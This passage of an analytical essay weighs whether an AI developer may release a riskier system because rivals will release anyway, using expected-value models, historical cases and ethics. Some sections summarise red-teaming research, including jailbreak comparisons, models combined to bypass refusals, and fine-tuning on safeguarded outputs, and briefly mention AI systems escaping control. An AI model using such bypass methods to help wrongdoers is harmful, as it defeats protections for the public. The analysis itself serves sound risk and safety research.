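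The speed of research inside each company is even harder to see. *My picture of the present in AI*, an informed outsider's post from early 2026, estimated that AI tools had sped up engineering work about 1.6 times at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The post appeared just before Anthropic announced Mythos, and its author then published revised views. By November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged from METR's redacted study that the company had already crossed it. If a rival's research has doubled in speed, the rival can make up a lag in three months that would have taken six at the old pace. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see inside AI companies,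 and it plans to let outside evaluators work there.

### When the rival will release

A company that can build a system may still wait to release it. Evidence about when it will do so includes announced dates, the intervals between past releases and reports of testing by outsiders. Announced dates are the most precise but give little notice. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to a joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). Eleven days' notice is too short to help a developer decide whether to begin months of safety work.

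The pace of a rival's past releases gives more warning but is less precise. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August. The August internal model in Kaplan's charts already had almost the same loss as the later Fable 5.2, so a company can have a strong base model for some time before it sells a product of that quality. This is one company's record over a few months, and later training accounts for some of the delay.

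Silence is the most misleading signal, because a rival that has finished a system and is quietly testing it looks the same from outside as one that is months behind. A nervous developer may take the silence as a sign of an imminent launch when the rival is still testing, as the developer would want.

### How strong its safeguards will be

A developer can be fairly confident that the safeguards on rivals' open-weight models will be weak. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that these safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls access to the models. Government checks may not help much. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that the White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews did not appear to cover open models.

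For closed models, the best evidence has come from companies testing each other's systems. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about drugs and biological weapons, but o3 did at least as well as Claude Opus 4 on most of its measures. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at putting the developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, whereas OpenAI's models answered more often and made more mistakes.

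Neither company could conclude that it was the careful one, which is perhaps the most useful result for a developer inclined to assume that about itself. But the exchange covered less than a developer needs to know for a release decision. Both companies relaxed some of the outer safeguards for the tests, so the results reflect the models' own behaviour more than the filters that real users encounter. The tests also covered only public models, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out.

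Later testing has been more one-sided. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses AI to probe other models for bad behaviour, and tried it on 14 models from several developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out slightly ahead of GPT-5. This is some evidence, but it deserves less weight than the less flattering results of the summer because Anthropic was testing its own model. Kaplan's comparison with OpenAI in December covered ability only. Governments have provided some of the missing outside testing. UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models at hacking, and CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

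Testing Anthropic's public models would not have revealed some of the failures it disclosed in August. Mowshowitz describes one in which a contractor's traffic ran without biological filters for almost a year because it was labeled as internal. The traffic involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A rival that judged Anthropic by its published safeguards would have overrated the actual ones. Rivals can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a company that reports its failures is worse than one that doesn't. A developer knows its own lapses in detail but learns of its rivals' mainly through scandals, so it can overestimate or underestimate how careful they are by comparison.

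### Whether the rival's plans depend on the developer

A developer contributes to its rivals' progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Anthropic's August report, Anthropic accepts that rivals train on its models' outputs, use Claude in their own development and learn from its research, and that its success attracts investment to the field. A release can therefore speed up a rival's progress even if the rival doesn't change its plans.

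It is harder to judge whether the rival's managers would change their plans. Public statements are weak evidence, because a company gains from looking determined while it bargains and from looking responsible when regulators are listening. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits and, to support the proposal, published data that helped OpenAI's competitors. This suggests that OpenAI's plans are not completely fixed, but it is far from proof that OpenAI would wait if a rival did.

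### Rivals misjudged in the past

The scientists who feared a German atomic bomb in 1939 had good reasons. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission a few months earlier, and Germany had excellent physicists and access to uranium. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb. The Allies found convincing proof of this only in November 1944, when an American mission captured papers in Strasbourg, as its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, recounted in *Alsos* (1947). Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the American project to deter Hitler, left when the German threat disappeared, but the project continued and almost all his colleagues stayed.

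In the late 1950s, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. This "missile gap" became an issue in the 1960 presidential election. By September 1961, satellite photographs had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the number ready was probably about four. In *Why Policy Makers Should Beware Claims of New "Arms Races"* (2022), Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl use the missile gap to argue that governments should check claims of an arms race before acting on them.

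With the Soviet atomic bomb, the United States made the opposite mistake and underestimated its rival. In July 1949 American intelligence put the earliest possible date for a Soviet test at mid-1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the American project, had expected a much longer wait, partly because he thought the Soviets lacked uranium. They found more than he expected, and spies had given them an American design. An AI developer could make similar mistakes by relying too much on a rival's shortage of chips or forgetting that the rival can copy. The German broadcaster DW writes that China's lag behind the United States in AI has shrunk from up to five years to a few months, though it is unclear how many experts ever believed the higher figure.

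Three cases can't show which mistake is more common. But in all three, secrecy forced people to reason from what the rival could plausibly do. In 1949, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb before the date US intelligence had called the "earliest possible".

### From evidence to a release date

The developer can combine this evidence in a weighted table like the one it used for its own system, with a row for each situation the rival might be in. In the invented example, the further safety work takes three months.

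| Rival's situation | Weight | Releases within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It already has a comparable system in-house | 30% | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| It is a few months behind, as its public models suggest | 50% | 20% | 60% | 85% |
| It has hit trouble, or is choosing to hold back | 20% | 0% | 10% | 45% |
| **Weighted average** | | **31%** | **59%** | **80%** |

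The 0.8 in the original example is the chance that the rival releases within a year. The chance that it releases during the three-month delay is only 31%. A developer that says "they will release anyway" is probably right that the rival will release within the year, but that release probably won't come during the delay.

A developer can easily update the table. If three months pass without a release, the chance that the rival had a comparable system all along falls from 30% to 13%, and the chance of a release in the following three months is 41%. A developer that expects the rival to react should fill in the table twice, once for releasing now and once for holding back. It should also estimate the rival's safeguards separately for each row, since a rival that releases within weeks may have tested less.

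Self-interest can bias estimates of how close and how careful rivals are. During the missile gap, the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave higher estimates of Soviet strength than the CIA, while the Army and Navy gave lower ones. The evidence was thin enough that each service could choose the reading that suited it without lying. An AI developer that wants to release a system has the same freedom. It will tend to be persuaded by evidence that a rival is close and careless, because such a rival makes the developer's own release look less harmful. When the same company talks to investors, it has a reason to describe its lead as large. People who want AI development to slow down are tempted to see rivals as distant or ready to cooperate. Self-interest doesn't explain every error, however, since the scientists of 1939 erred because they were afraid of Hitler.

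One precaution is to have people with no stake in the release set the weights before they know the results of the developer's own safety tests. Another is to check how much a biased weight would change the estimates. Suppose the developer moved 20 points of weight from the second row to the first because it had convinced itself that the rival was ready. The estimated chance of the rival releasing within a year would rise only from 80% to 82%, but the chance of it releasing during the delay would rise from 31% to 41%.

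## Calculating how much a release adds to total risk

Once a developer has estimated how dangerous its own system and its rival's are, it has to work out how much risk its release would add. A developer that wants to release will hope that it adds very little because a worse system will exist anyway. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) take the view that a release adds very little if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a set of guidelines from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI.

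That view is sometimes right, depending on how the dangers of the two systems combine. In the invented example, the same inputs can give answers that differ by a factor of about five.

### Two ways to combine the same figures

Suppose the dangers are independent, so that each system could cause its own catastrophe whatever happens with the other. The rival's system causes one with a probability of 0.8 × 4%, or 3.2%. If the developer releases now, the world avoids catastrophe only if both systems do, and the chance of that is 0.98 × 0.968, or 94.86%. The chance of catastrophe is therefore 5.14%. If the developer holds back, its own risk is 0.5% instead of 2%, and the same calculation gives 3.68%. The difference is the added risk:

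(2% − 0.5%) × (1 − 0.8 × 4%) ≈ 1.45 percentage points

Now suppose instead that all the danger comes from wrongdoers, who use the riskiest system they can get. If the rival releases, they use its system, and the risk is 4% whatever the developer does. If the rival doesn't release, they use the developer's system, and the risk is 2% or 0.5%. Releasing now gives a total of 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 2%, or 3.6%. Holding back gives 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 0.5%, or 3.3%. The added risk is only 0.3 points:

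(2% − 0.5%) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.3 percentage points

If the dangers from the two systems are independent, the rival has little effect on how much risk the developer's release adds. The release adds no risk only if the rival's system causes a catastrophe itself, which has a probability of 3.2%. If wrongdoers pick the riskiest system, the developer's release adds no risk whenever the rival's system is available, which has a probability of 80%.

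| Chance that the rival releases | Added risk if the dangers are independent | Added risk if wrongdoers use the riskiest system |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.50 points | 1.50 points |
| 31% | 1.48 points | 1.04 points |
| 80% | 1.45 points | 0.30 points |
| 100% | 1.44 points | 0 points |

The 31% row uses the chance that a rival releases its system during the three months of further safety work, and the 80% row uses the chance that it does so within a year. If attackers try a new system as soon as it appears, most of the extra danger from an early release falls within those three months, and the added risk is closer to 1 point than to 0.3. If the danger is spread over several years, the rival's system will probably be available for most of that time, and even 80% may be too low.

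The low figure of 0.3 points also requires the rival's system to be more dangerous than the developer's. If the rival's risk were 1% instead of 4%, wrongdoers would prefer the developer's early version whether or not the rival released. The total risk would be 2% if the developer released now and 0.9% if it held back (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 0.5%), so releasing would add 1.1 points. A developer that wrongly put the rival's risk at 4% would calculate an added risk of only 0.3 points.

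### What has to be true for the low figure

Williams and colleagues divide the "worse system" argument into three claims that a company has to establish before it weakens its own safeguards: the rival's model has the dangerous ability, the rival's safeguards are weaker, and matching them wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk.

A company is likely to make mistakes in the first two judgements because it can see so little of what its rivals are doing. Even its own model can be hard to classify. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

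As a rough example, suppose the developer is 80% sure of each judgement, its errors are unrelated, and any error puts it back in the independent case. The probability that all three judgements are correct is then 51%, and the average added risk is 0.51 × 0.3 + 0.49 × 1.45, or about 0.86 points. That is nearly three times the 0.3 points the developer would get by assuming all three were correct.

The third judgement depends on the kind of danger. For misuse, Williams and colleagues say a second risky model would add no risk if bad actors know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

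A bad actor might not know which model is riskiest and might use the best-known one. In that case, a famous developer that weakens its safeguards adds risk even if a lesser-known rival has weaker ones. Publicity about the rival's model would reduce this added risk over time.

Switching to another model is usually easy, but people can't always use a model that has been released. Moonshot paused new subscriptions to Kimi K3 when demand exceeded its capacity, as Taboga (2026) recounts in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Anyone with the weights can run an open model without a subscription, but Tse and colleagues point out that the largest ones take a lot of computing power and skill to run and modify. They conclude that the misuse risk from frontier open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. If so, a state's hackers could easily replace the developer's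 system with the rival's, whereas a lone attacker might depend on whichever company offers a convenient service. The developer's release could then add almost nothing to the risk from state hackers but a good deal to the risk from lone attackers.

Accident risks from different systems still add up, because nobody chooses the most dangerous system on purpose and a rival's unsafe chatbot doesn't make the developer's users any safer. Williams and colleagues expect loss-of-control risks to add up too, and possibly to compound, since systems that escaped human control might exchange code or strategies.

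Loss of control may not be fully independent across systems, because developers use similar training methods and their systems may share a hidden flaw. If the developer's early version would escape control only in circumstances in which the rival's system would escape too, two escapes might do no more harm than one, and the calculation would be the same as for wrongdoers who use the riskiest system. Nobody knows how strongly these failures are correlated, so the added risk probably lies between the estimates for full independence and complete overlap.

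A developer can estimate each kind of risk separately. Suppose that further safety work would remove 1 point of misuse risk and 0.5 points of loss-of-control risk, that wrongdoers use the riskiest system, and that loss of control is independent. Releasing without that work then adds about 0.2 × 1 + 0.97 × 0.5, or roughly 0.7 points. Loss of control accounts for about 0.5 of those points, although it was the smaller of the two figures. A developer that justifies its release by the rival's existence should therefore worry most about the dangers that the rival's system doesn't replace.

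### Systems used together

The riskiest-system case assumes that a wrongdoer uses one system at a time. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested what happens when someone uses two. On a task that involved writing code with a deliberate security hole, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, together succeeded 43% of the time, while neither exceeded about 3% alone. Alone, Claude refused the harmful requests and Llama mostly lacked the skill. The experiment used models from 2023 and 2024, and another AI model graded the results, but grading errors are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

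Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that harmless answers from a safeguarded model helped an open model close about 40% of the gap in dangerous chemistry ability between it and an unrestricted frontier model.

In light of these results, a careless rival increases the risk the developer adds, because wrongdoers can use the careless system to exploit the careful one. In the earlier calculations, the rival's presence reduced that added risk or left it about the same. Suppose that having both systems available creates a further 1% chance of catastrophe, and that the developer's planned safety work would remove that chance. The rival is present with a probability of 0.8, so an early release would add another 0.8 percentage points, raising the added risk in the riskiest-system case from 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points.

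But the planned work may not prevent this danger. Better filters would do little if the wrongdoer asks the careful system only for harmless things. The danger would then be much the same whether the developer released now or later, so most of it would not count toward the added risk of releasing now. It would still count against releasing the system at all. Kaunismaa and colleagues found that training on harmless answers worked less well than training on harmful ones, so filters still have some value.

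The size of the effect also depends on how far behind the weaker system is. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports that the gains are generally more modest when the weaker model is close to the frontier, though they were still large for some pairs of models. In general, the further behind a rival is, the more its system complements the developer's rather than substituting for it, so a developer can't safely assume that a weak, careless rival reduces the risk added by its own release.

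### Drawing users away from a riskier rival

A release might reduce total harm if it draws people away from a more harmful system. Risk managers accept a general version of this idea, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes as the principle "globally at least equivalent". Under this principle, a risk may be acceptable if equal or greater reductions have been made elsewhere. For an AI release, the reduction has to come from people who stop using the rival's system, but the release also adds risk by attracting new users.

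Let *a* be the rate of harm per user of the developer's system and *b* the higher rate for the rival's. The release draws *D* users away from the rival and attracts *N* people who would otherwise have used neither. The displaced users used to cause or suffer *bD* of harm. After the release, both groups together account for *a*(*N* + *D*). Total harm falls only if *a*(*N* + *D*) is less than *bD*, which is the same as:

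*N* / *D* < (*b* − *a*) / *a*

Suppose the rival's system causes 4 serious accidents a year per million users and the developer's causes 2. The right-hand side is (4 − 2) / 2, or 1, so the release reduces harm only if it attracts fewer new users than it draws from the rival. If it draws 300,000 users from the rival and attracts 200,000 new ones, accidents among these users fall from 1.2 to 1.0 a year. If it attracts 400,000 new ones instead, accidents rise to 1.4.

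Phillips (2009) applies the same reasoning to tobacco in *Debunking the claim that abstinence is usually healthier for smokers*. He argues that smokers should be told about products such as smokeless tobacco, which he estimates to be about 99% less risky than cigarettes. At that ratio, it would take 99 new users to cancel the benefit of one smoker who switched. With his worst-case estimate of a 95% reduction, it would take 19. Phillips advocates such products, but *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society* cites a modelling study with a similar result for snus, a Swedish oral tobacco. In that study, 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus to offset each smoker who switched. The argument is strong for tobacco because the difference in risk is so large. If a developer's system were only twice as safe as its rival's, far fewer new users would cancel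 the benefit.

There isn't much evidence on how many users a new AI model takes from rivals. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) looked at three releases in early 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew use mainly from Anthropic's own previous model. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users quickly without any obvious fall in the use of competing models. This suggests that *N* was large and *D* small, which weakens the displacement argument.

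But displacement can be hard to see in a growing market. If a rival's use would have doubled but stays level instead, the rival has missed out on users even though its use hasn't fallen. Taboga reports that OpenRouter's weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens (the chunks of text that models process) in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Use of the leading closed companies' models grew nearly fortyfold, yet their share fell from 64% to 23%. OpenRouter's data also leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so neither study is enough to determine the ratio for the whole market.

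Some customers use several models. When an application adds the developer's model but keeps the rival's, the new model hasn't fully replaced the rival's. Fradkin found this in four popular applications. It may be less common elsewhere, since *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that only 35.8% of OpenRouter applications use at least two models.

The formula has two further limits. It assumes that the rival has already released its system, since before then there are no users to draw away from it. It also treats users as interchangeable, which is reasonable for accidents but not for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who wants weak safeguards has no reason to leave the rival for a safer system, so the release may attract many harmless users without reducing the danger from the few who intend harm.

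Showing that release is better than never releasing also doesn't show that it is better than a short delay. Suppose that three months of further work would cut the developer's rate from 2 accidents per million users a year to 0.5. With 300,000 displaced users and 200,000 new ones, the first year would look like this:

| Choice | Accidents in the first year |
|---|---|
| Never release | 1.20 |
| Release now and leave the system unchanged | 1.00 |
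| Hold back for three months, then release the safer version | 0.49 |
| Release now and install the safeguards after three months | 0.44 |

Releasing now and leaving the system unchanged is better than never releasing, but it causes about twice as many accidents as a short delay. Releasing now and finishing the safety work on schedule gives the best result. This supports early release when the danger consists of ordinary accidents and the company can update its system. The argument doesn't apply to open weights, because users can keep running the old version. It also depends on the company giving the safety work the same priority once the product is selling.

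### How small additions accumulate

A developer can get all these estimates right and still help make the world much more dangerous. Williams and colleagues describe two ways in which measuring risk against competitors could erode safety standards. The quicker one is a race to the bottom. If every company may match the least careful one, a single company that drops its safeguards allows all the others to drop theirs.

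The Frontier Model Forum worries about "risk creep", also called the boiling frog problem, in which small increases in risk slowly add up. Suppose a rule allows each release to be a tenth riskier than the riskiest system on the market, which starts at a 4% risk. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the riskiest system has a risk of 1.1^10 × 4%, or about 10.4%, even though no company added much compared with the one before it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises a similar worry about baselines that include the riskiest models already available. One remedy is to also report risk against a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, which doesn't move when a competitor becomes less careful.

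Other industries also compare new risks with existing ones. The European transport principle GAMAB, a French abbreviation for "globally at least as good", requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But GAMAB holds newcomers to an established standard, whereas a developer that matches a careless rival is using the worst system as its standard. Williams and colleagues remark that it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its precautions because a competitor had killed more passengers. They mention biosecurity research as a partial exception, because a laboratory that works with a virus already present in other laboratories may add relatively little risk. Those laboratories are strictly regulated, though, so there is an enforced limit on the existing risk.

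Comparing a release with a rival's can still be legitimate, despite the erosion argument. If a dangerous ability really is available to everyone, a company that spends months blocking it may be wasting effort that could prevent some other harm. But the calculation becomes misleading when each company treats the others' behaviour as fixed, because the others are partly reacting to what it does.

### Whether making no difference is an excuse

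Suppose two developers each run a system with a 4% risk, better safeguards would cut either system's risk to 0.5%, and wrongdoers can freely use whichever system has weaker safeguards. If only one developer improves its safeguards, wrongdoers use the other system and the risk stays at 4%, so each developer can truthfully say that its own carelessness adds nothing. But if both improved their safeguards, the risk would fall to 0.5%, so they are jointly responsible for 3.5 percentage points of risk, even though neither is responsible for it alone.

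Philosophers have discussed this problem for decades. Jonathan Glover's 1975 essay *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, Glover 2003) considers a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that the research shouldn't happen but says, correctly, that someone else will do it otherwise. Glover judges actions by their consequences, so he can't dismiss this defence by calling weapons research wrong in itself. He notes that the same defence would excuse a hired killer, since someone else can always be found to take the job.

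Part of Glover's answer concerns harms too small to notice. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of the total, however small. This principle fits the boiling frog well. A company can't excuse adding a tenth more risk by saying that nobody could measure the difference, if many companies do the same and the total is large.

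Glover's beans example fits the two developers less well. Glover distinguishes it from cases with a sharp threshold, such as an election, where one more vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing. When wrongdoers need only one of the two careless systems, releasing the second is more like casting that extra vote.

Derek Parfit addressed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with an example in which two people shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. If we ask only what difference each shooter made, neither harmed him, which is absurd. Parfit argues that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. The two developers are in the same position as the shooters, so by this standard neither can use the other as an excuse.

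Parfit's principle shows more clearly that the two developers are acting wrongly together than what either one should do next. If the rival will keep its weak safeguards whatever happens, a developer that improves its own loses money and users and, in this example, protects nobody. A developer that ignored this loss could be accused of caring more about its innocence than about results. The principle gives the developer a strong reason to try to change both companies' behaviour, but it is less clear that the principle requires a sacrifice that achieves nothing.

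Glover's more practical reply is that acts usually make some difference. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can do something more useful instead, and the refusal may slightly change what colleagues consider respectable. Small influences can also grow through what Glover calls spirals, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it. He admits that these effects may be too weak to matter for an obscure scientist with a family to support, but says that someone as prominent as Bertrand Russell could make a big difference by refusing. A frontier AI developer is much closer to Russell's position, because it is one of a handful of companies, its rivals watch what it does, and its choices may affect theirs.

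Another objection is about fairness. Glover contrasts pushing a car with voting. Someone who stops pushing makes the work harder for the others, while someone who doesn't vote leaves the other voters no worse off. He takes the complaint about fairness seriously only in the first case. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, replies that people who care about fairness think it matters even when no one else bears a burden. Developers don't have to settle that dispute, because dropping safeguards is like ceasing to push the car. The company saves time and money, and makes it harder for its more careful competitors to keep their own safeguards.

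A developer may also reply that it is choosing the lesser evil. This is a stronger defence than saying the release makes no difference, because the developer is claiming that the release leaves people better off. The usual example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and they offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Williams doubted that the answer was as obvious as a strict utilitarian would think, since it also matters what a person does themselves. Glover replies that a visitor who refuses in order to stay innocent leaves other people to suffer for it. The same criticism applies to a developer that holds back a safer product to keep its conscience clear while people come to harm using the rival's.

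But a developer has to show that releasing is the lesser evil. In the running example, releasing now raises total risk by 0.3 points on one assumption and 1.45 on the other, so the developer would need to point to some further benefit, such as enough displaced users or a later gain in safety that the early release makes possible. The visitor also knows what the soldiers will do, whereas the developer is guessing about a rival and benefits from assuming that it is reckless. And the captives would presumably agree to the bargain, while most of the people exposed to an AI catastrophe have no say in the release.

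Courts sometimes hold a party liable for harm that would have happened without it. Under the standard test of causation in negligence, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, so two careless parties could both escape liability if either one's conduct would have been enough to cause the harm. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine had merged with another fire before reaching the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if the other fire might have done the same damage alone.

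Williams and colleagues give a similar example in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every operator liable. They don't offer a full legal analysis, and how courts would apply such rules to AI developers is uncertain. But they warn that a company that installs a safeguard and later weakens it to match a competitor would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, because installing the safeguard showed that it knew about the risk.

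## Setting the level of added risk that would justify release

A developer that has estimated its added risk still has to decide how much is too much. The expected-value rule is to release now if the benefit of doing so exceeds the added risk multiplied by the loss from a catastrophe:

benefit of releasing now > added risk × loss

The *break-even risk* is the added risk at which the two sides are equal. In the invented example it is 10 / 1,000, or one percentage point.

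If the dangers from the two systems are independent, releasing now adds 1.45 points of risk. The expected loss is 14.5 units for a gain of 10, so the developer should not release now. If wrongdoers use the riskiest system, the added risk over a year is 0.3 points and the expected loss is 3 units, so the developer should release. If only the three months of the delay matter, the second assumption gives 1.04 points of added risk, which is too close to the 1-point threshold to decide whether to release.

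A developer doesn't always need a single estimate of the added risk to apply the rule. It can release if its estimates run from 0.1 to 0.5 points and should hold back if they run from 2 to 6 points. It needs the weighted average only when the range of its estimates includes the bar.

The size of the catastrophe matters much more. Economists often value a life at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. On that basis, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. A catastrophe that killed 1,000 people would be a loss of $10 billion, so a release worth $100 million would have a break-even risk of 1%, as in the example. If the catastrophe killed a million people, the break-even risk for the same release would be 0.001%.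 The usual definitions of catastrophe cover both cases, so a developer should set a separate limit on added risk for each size of catastrophe.

### Private and public thresholds

Suppose the developer keeps the whole benefit of 10 but would bear only a tenth of the loss, or 100 units. Its break-even risk is then 10 / 100, or ten percentage points, which is ten times the public's. With an added risk of 1.45 points, the developer expects to gain 10 units and lose 1.45, while everyone else expects to gain nothing and lose about 13.

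In general, the most added risk a developer would accept in releasing a system is the most the public would accept, multiplied by the developer's share of the benefit and divided by its share of the loss. A developer with a tenth of each would accept the same added risk as the public.

A company can't lose more than it is worth, so the gap between its break-even risk and the public's widens as the catastrophe gets worse. If the loss were 10,000 units instead of 1,000, the public's break-even risk would fall to 0.1%, but the break-even risk for a company worth 100 units would stay at 10%.

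*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) concludes that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even bigger gambles than humanity as a whole should, presumably because they leave out later generations. The acceptable level of risk could therefore differ for the developer and for humanity even if a catastrophe would kill everyone, including the developer's staff. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble even for humanity.

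### How much risk faster AI could justify

The benefit of 10 is invented, but economists have tried to work out how much catastrophic risk the real benefits of advanced AI could justify. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a constant yearly chance of human extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as

yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life < growth rate

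where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts this value at about 6 for Americans today, based on $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 of consumption per person. If the yearly risk is 1%, the cost is 6% of consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should run the AI. If it is 2%, the cost is 12% and society should never switch it on.

As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop running the AI. The stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient of 1 and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, society should run the AI for 40 years. People would end up 55 times richer if they survived, but the total risk of extinction would be about one in three. With a coefficient of 2,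 society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption would be up 57% and the total risk would be 4%.

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment society adopts AI. Adoption is worthwhile if the risk is below a cut-off:

cut-off = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with successful AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table gives the cut-off for three kinds of success.

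| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little added risk, because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve a life. Longer lives justify far more risk, because the gain and the risk are both measured in years of life.

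Some people who work on AI have estimated risks between these cut-offs. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, and Amodei put it at 10–25%. Risks of that size are too high if AI only makes people richer and the coefficient is 2 or 3, but acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy. However, these estimates include catastrophes short of extinction, and they cover AI as a whole rather than a single release.

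Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% completely made up and doesn't claim to have found the right level of risk. He also points out that the models treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think the extinction risk is worse. The models also leave out safety work, and Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the analysis to pauses. After correcting a coding error in 2025, Houlden found that some pause was optimal in cases the original results had missed.

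The chance to learn about risks is another reason to go slowly. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how quickly different sectors should adopt a technology that could turn out to be harmful. In the model, the best path is gradual and typically speeds up as society learns about the risks. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress means that adoption should be slower. This weakens the argument for releasing a more capable system earlier because it is worth more, since greater capability also raises the damage if things go wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that firms that don't bear all the damage adopt inefficiently, and that a uniform rule for all sectors helps but generally isn't enough.

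### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) is much more favourable to speed. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence could cure most of what kills them.

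His simplest calculation assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 if it succeeds. They would live that long if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching at once raises life expectancy if the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

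The 97% figure assumes a choice between launching now and never launching, but developers can also delay, which Bostrom goes on to consider. In his basic model, people have about a 2.5% chance of dying in any year before the launch, so another year of safety work is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by roughly that much. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the best delay is 2.6 years, by which time the risk is about 3.4%. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, waiting never saves enough lives to be worthwhile.

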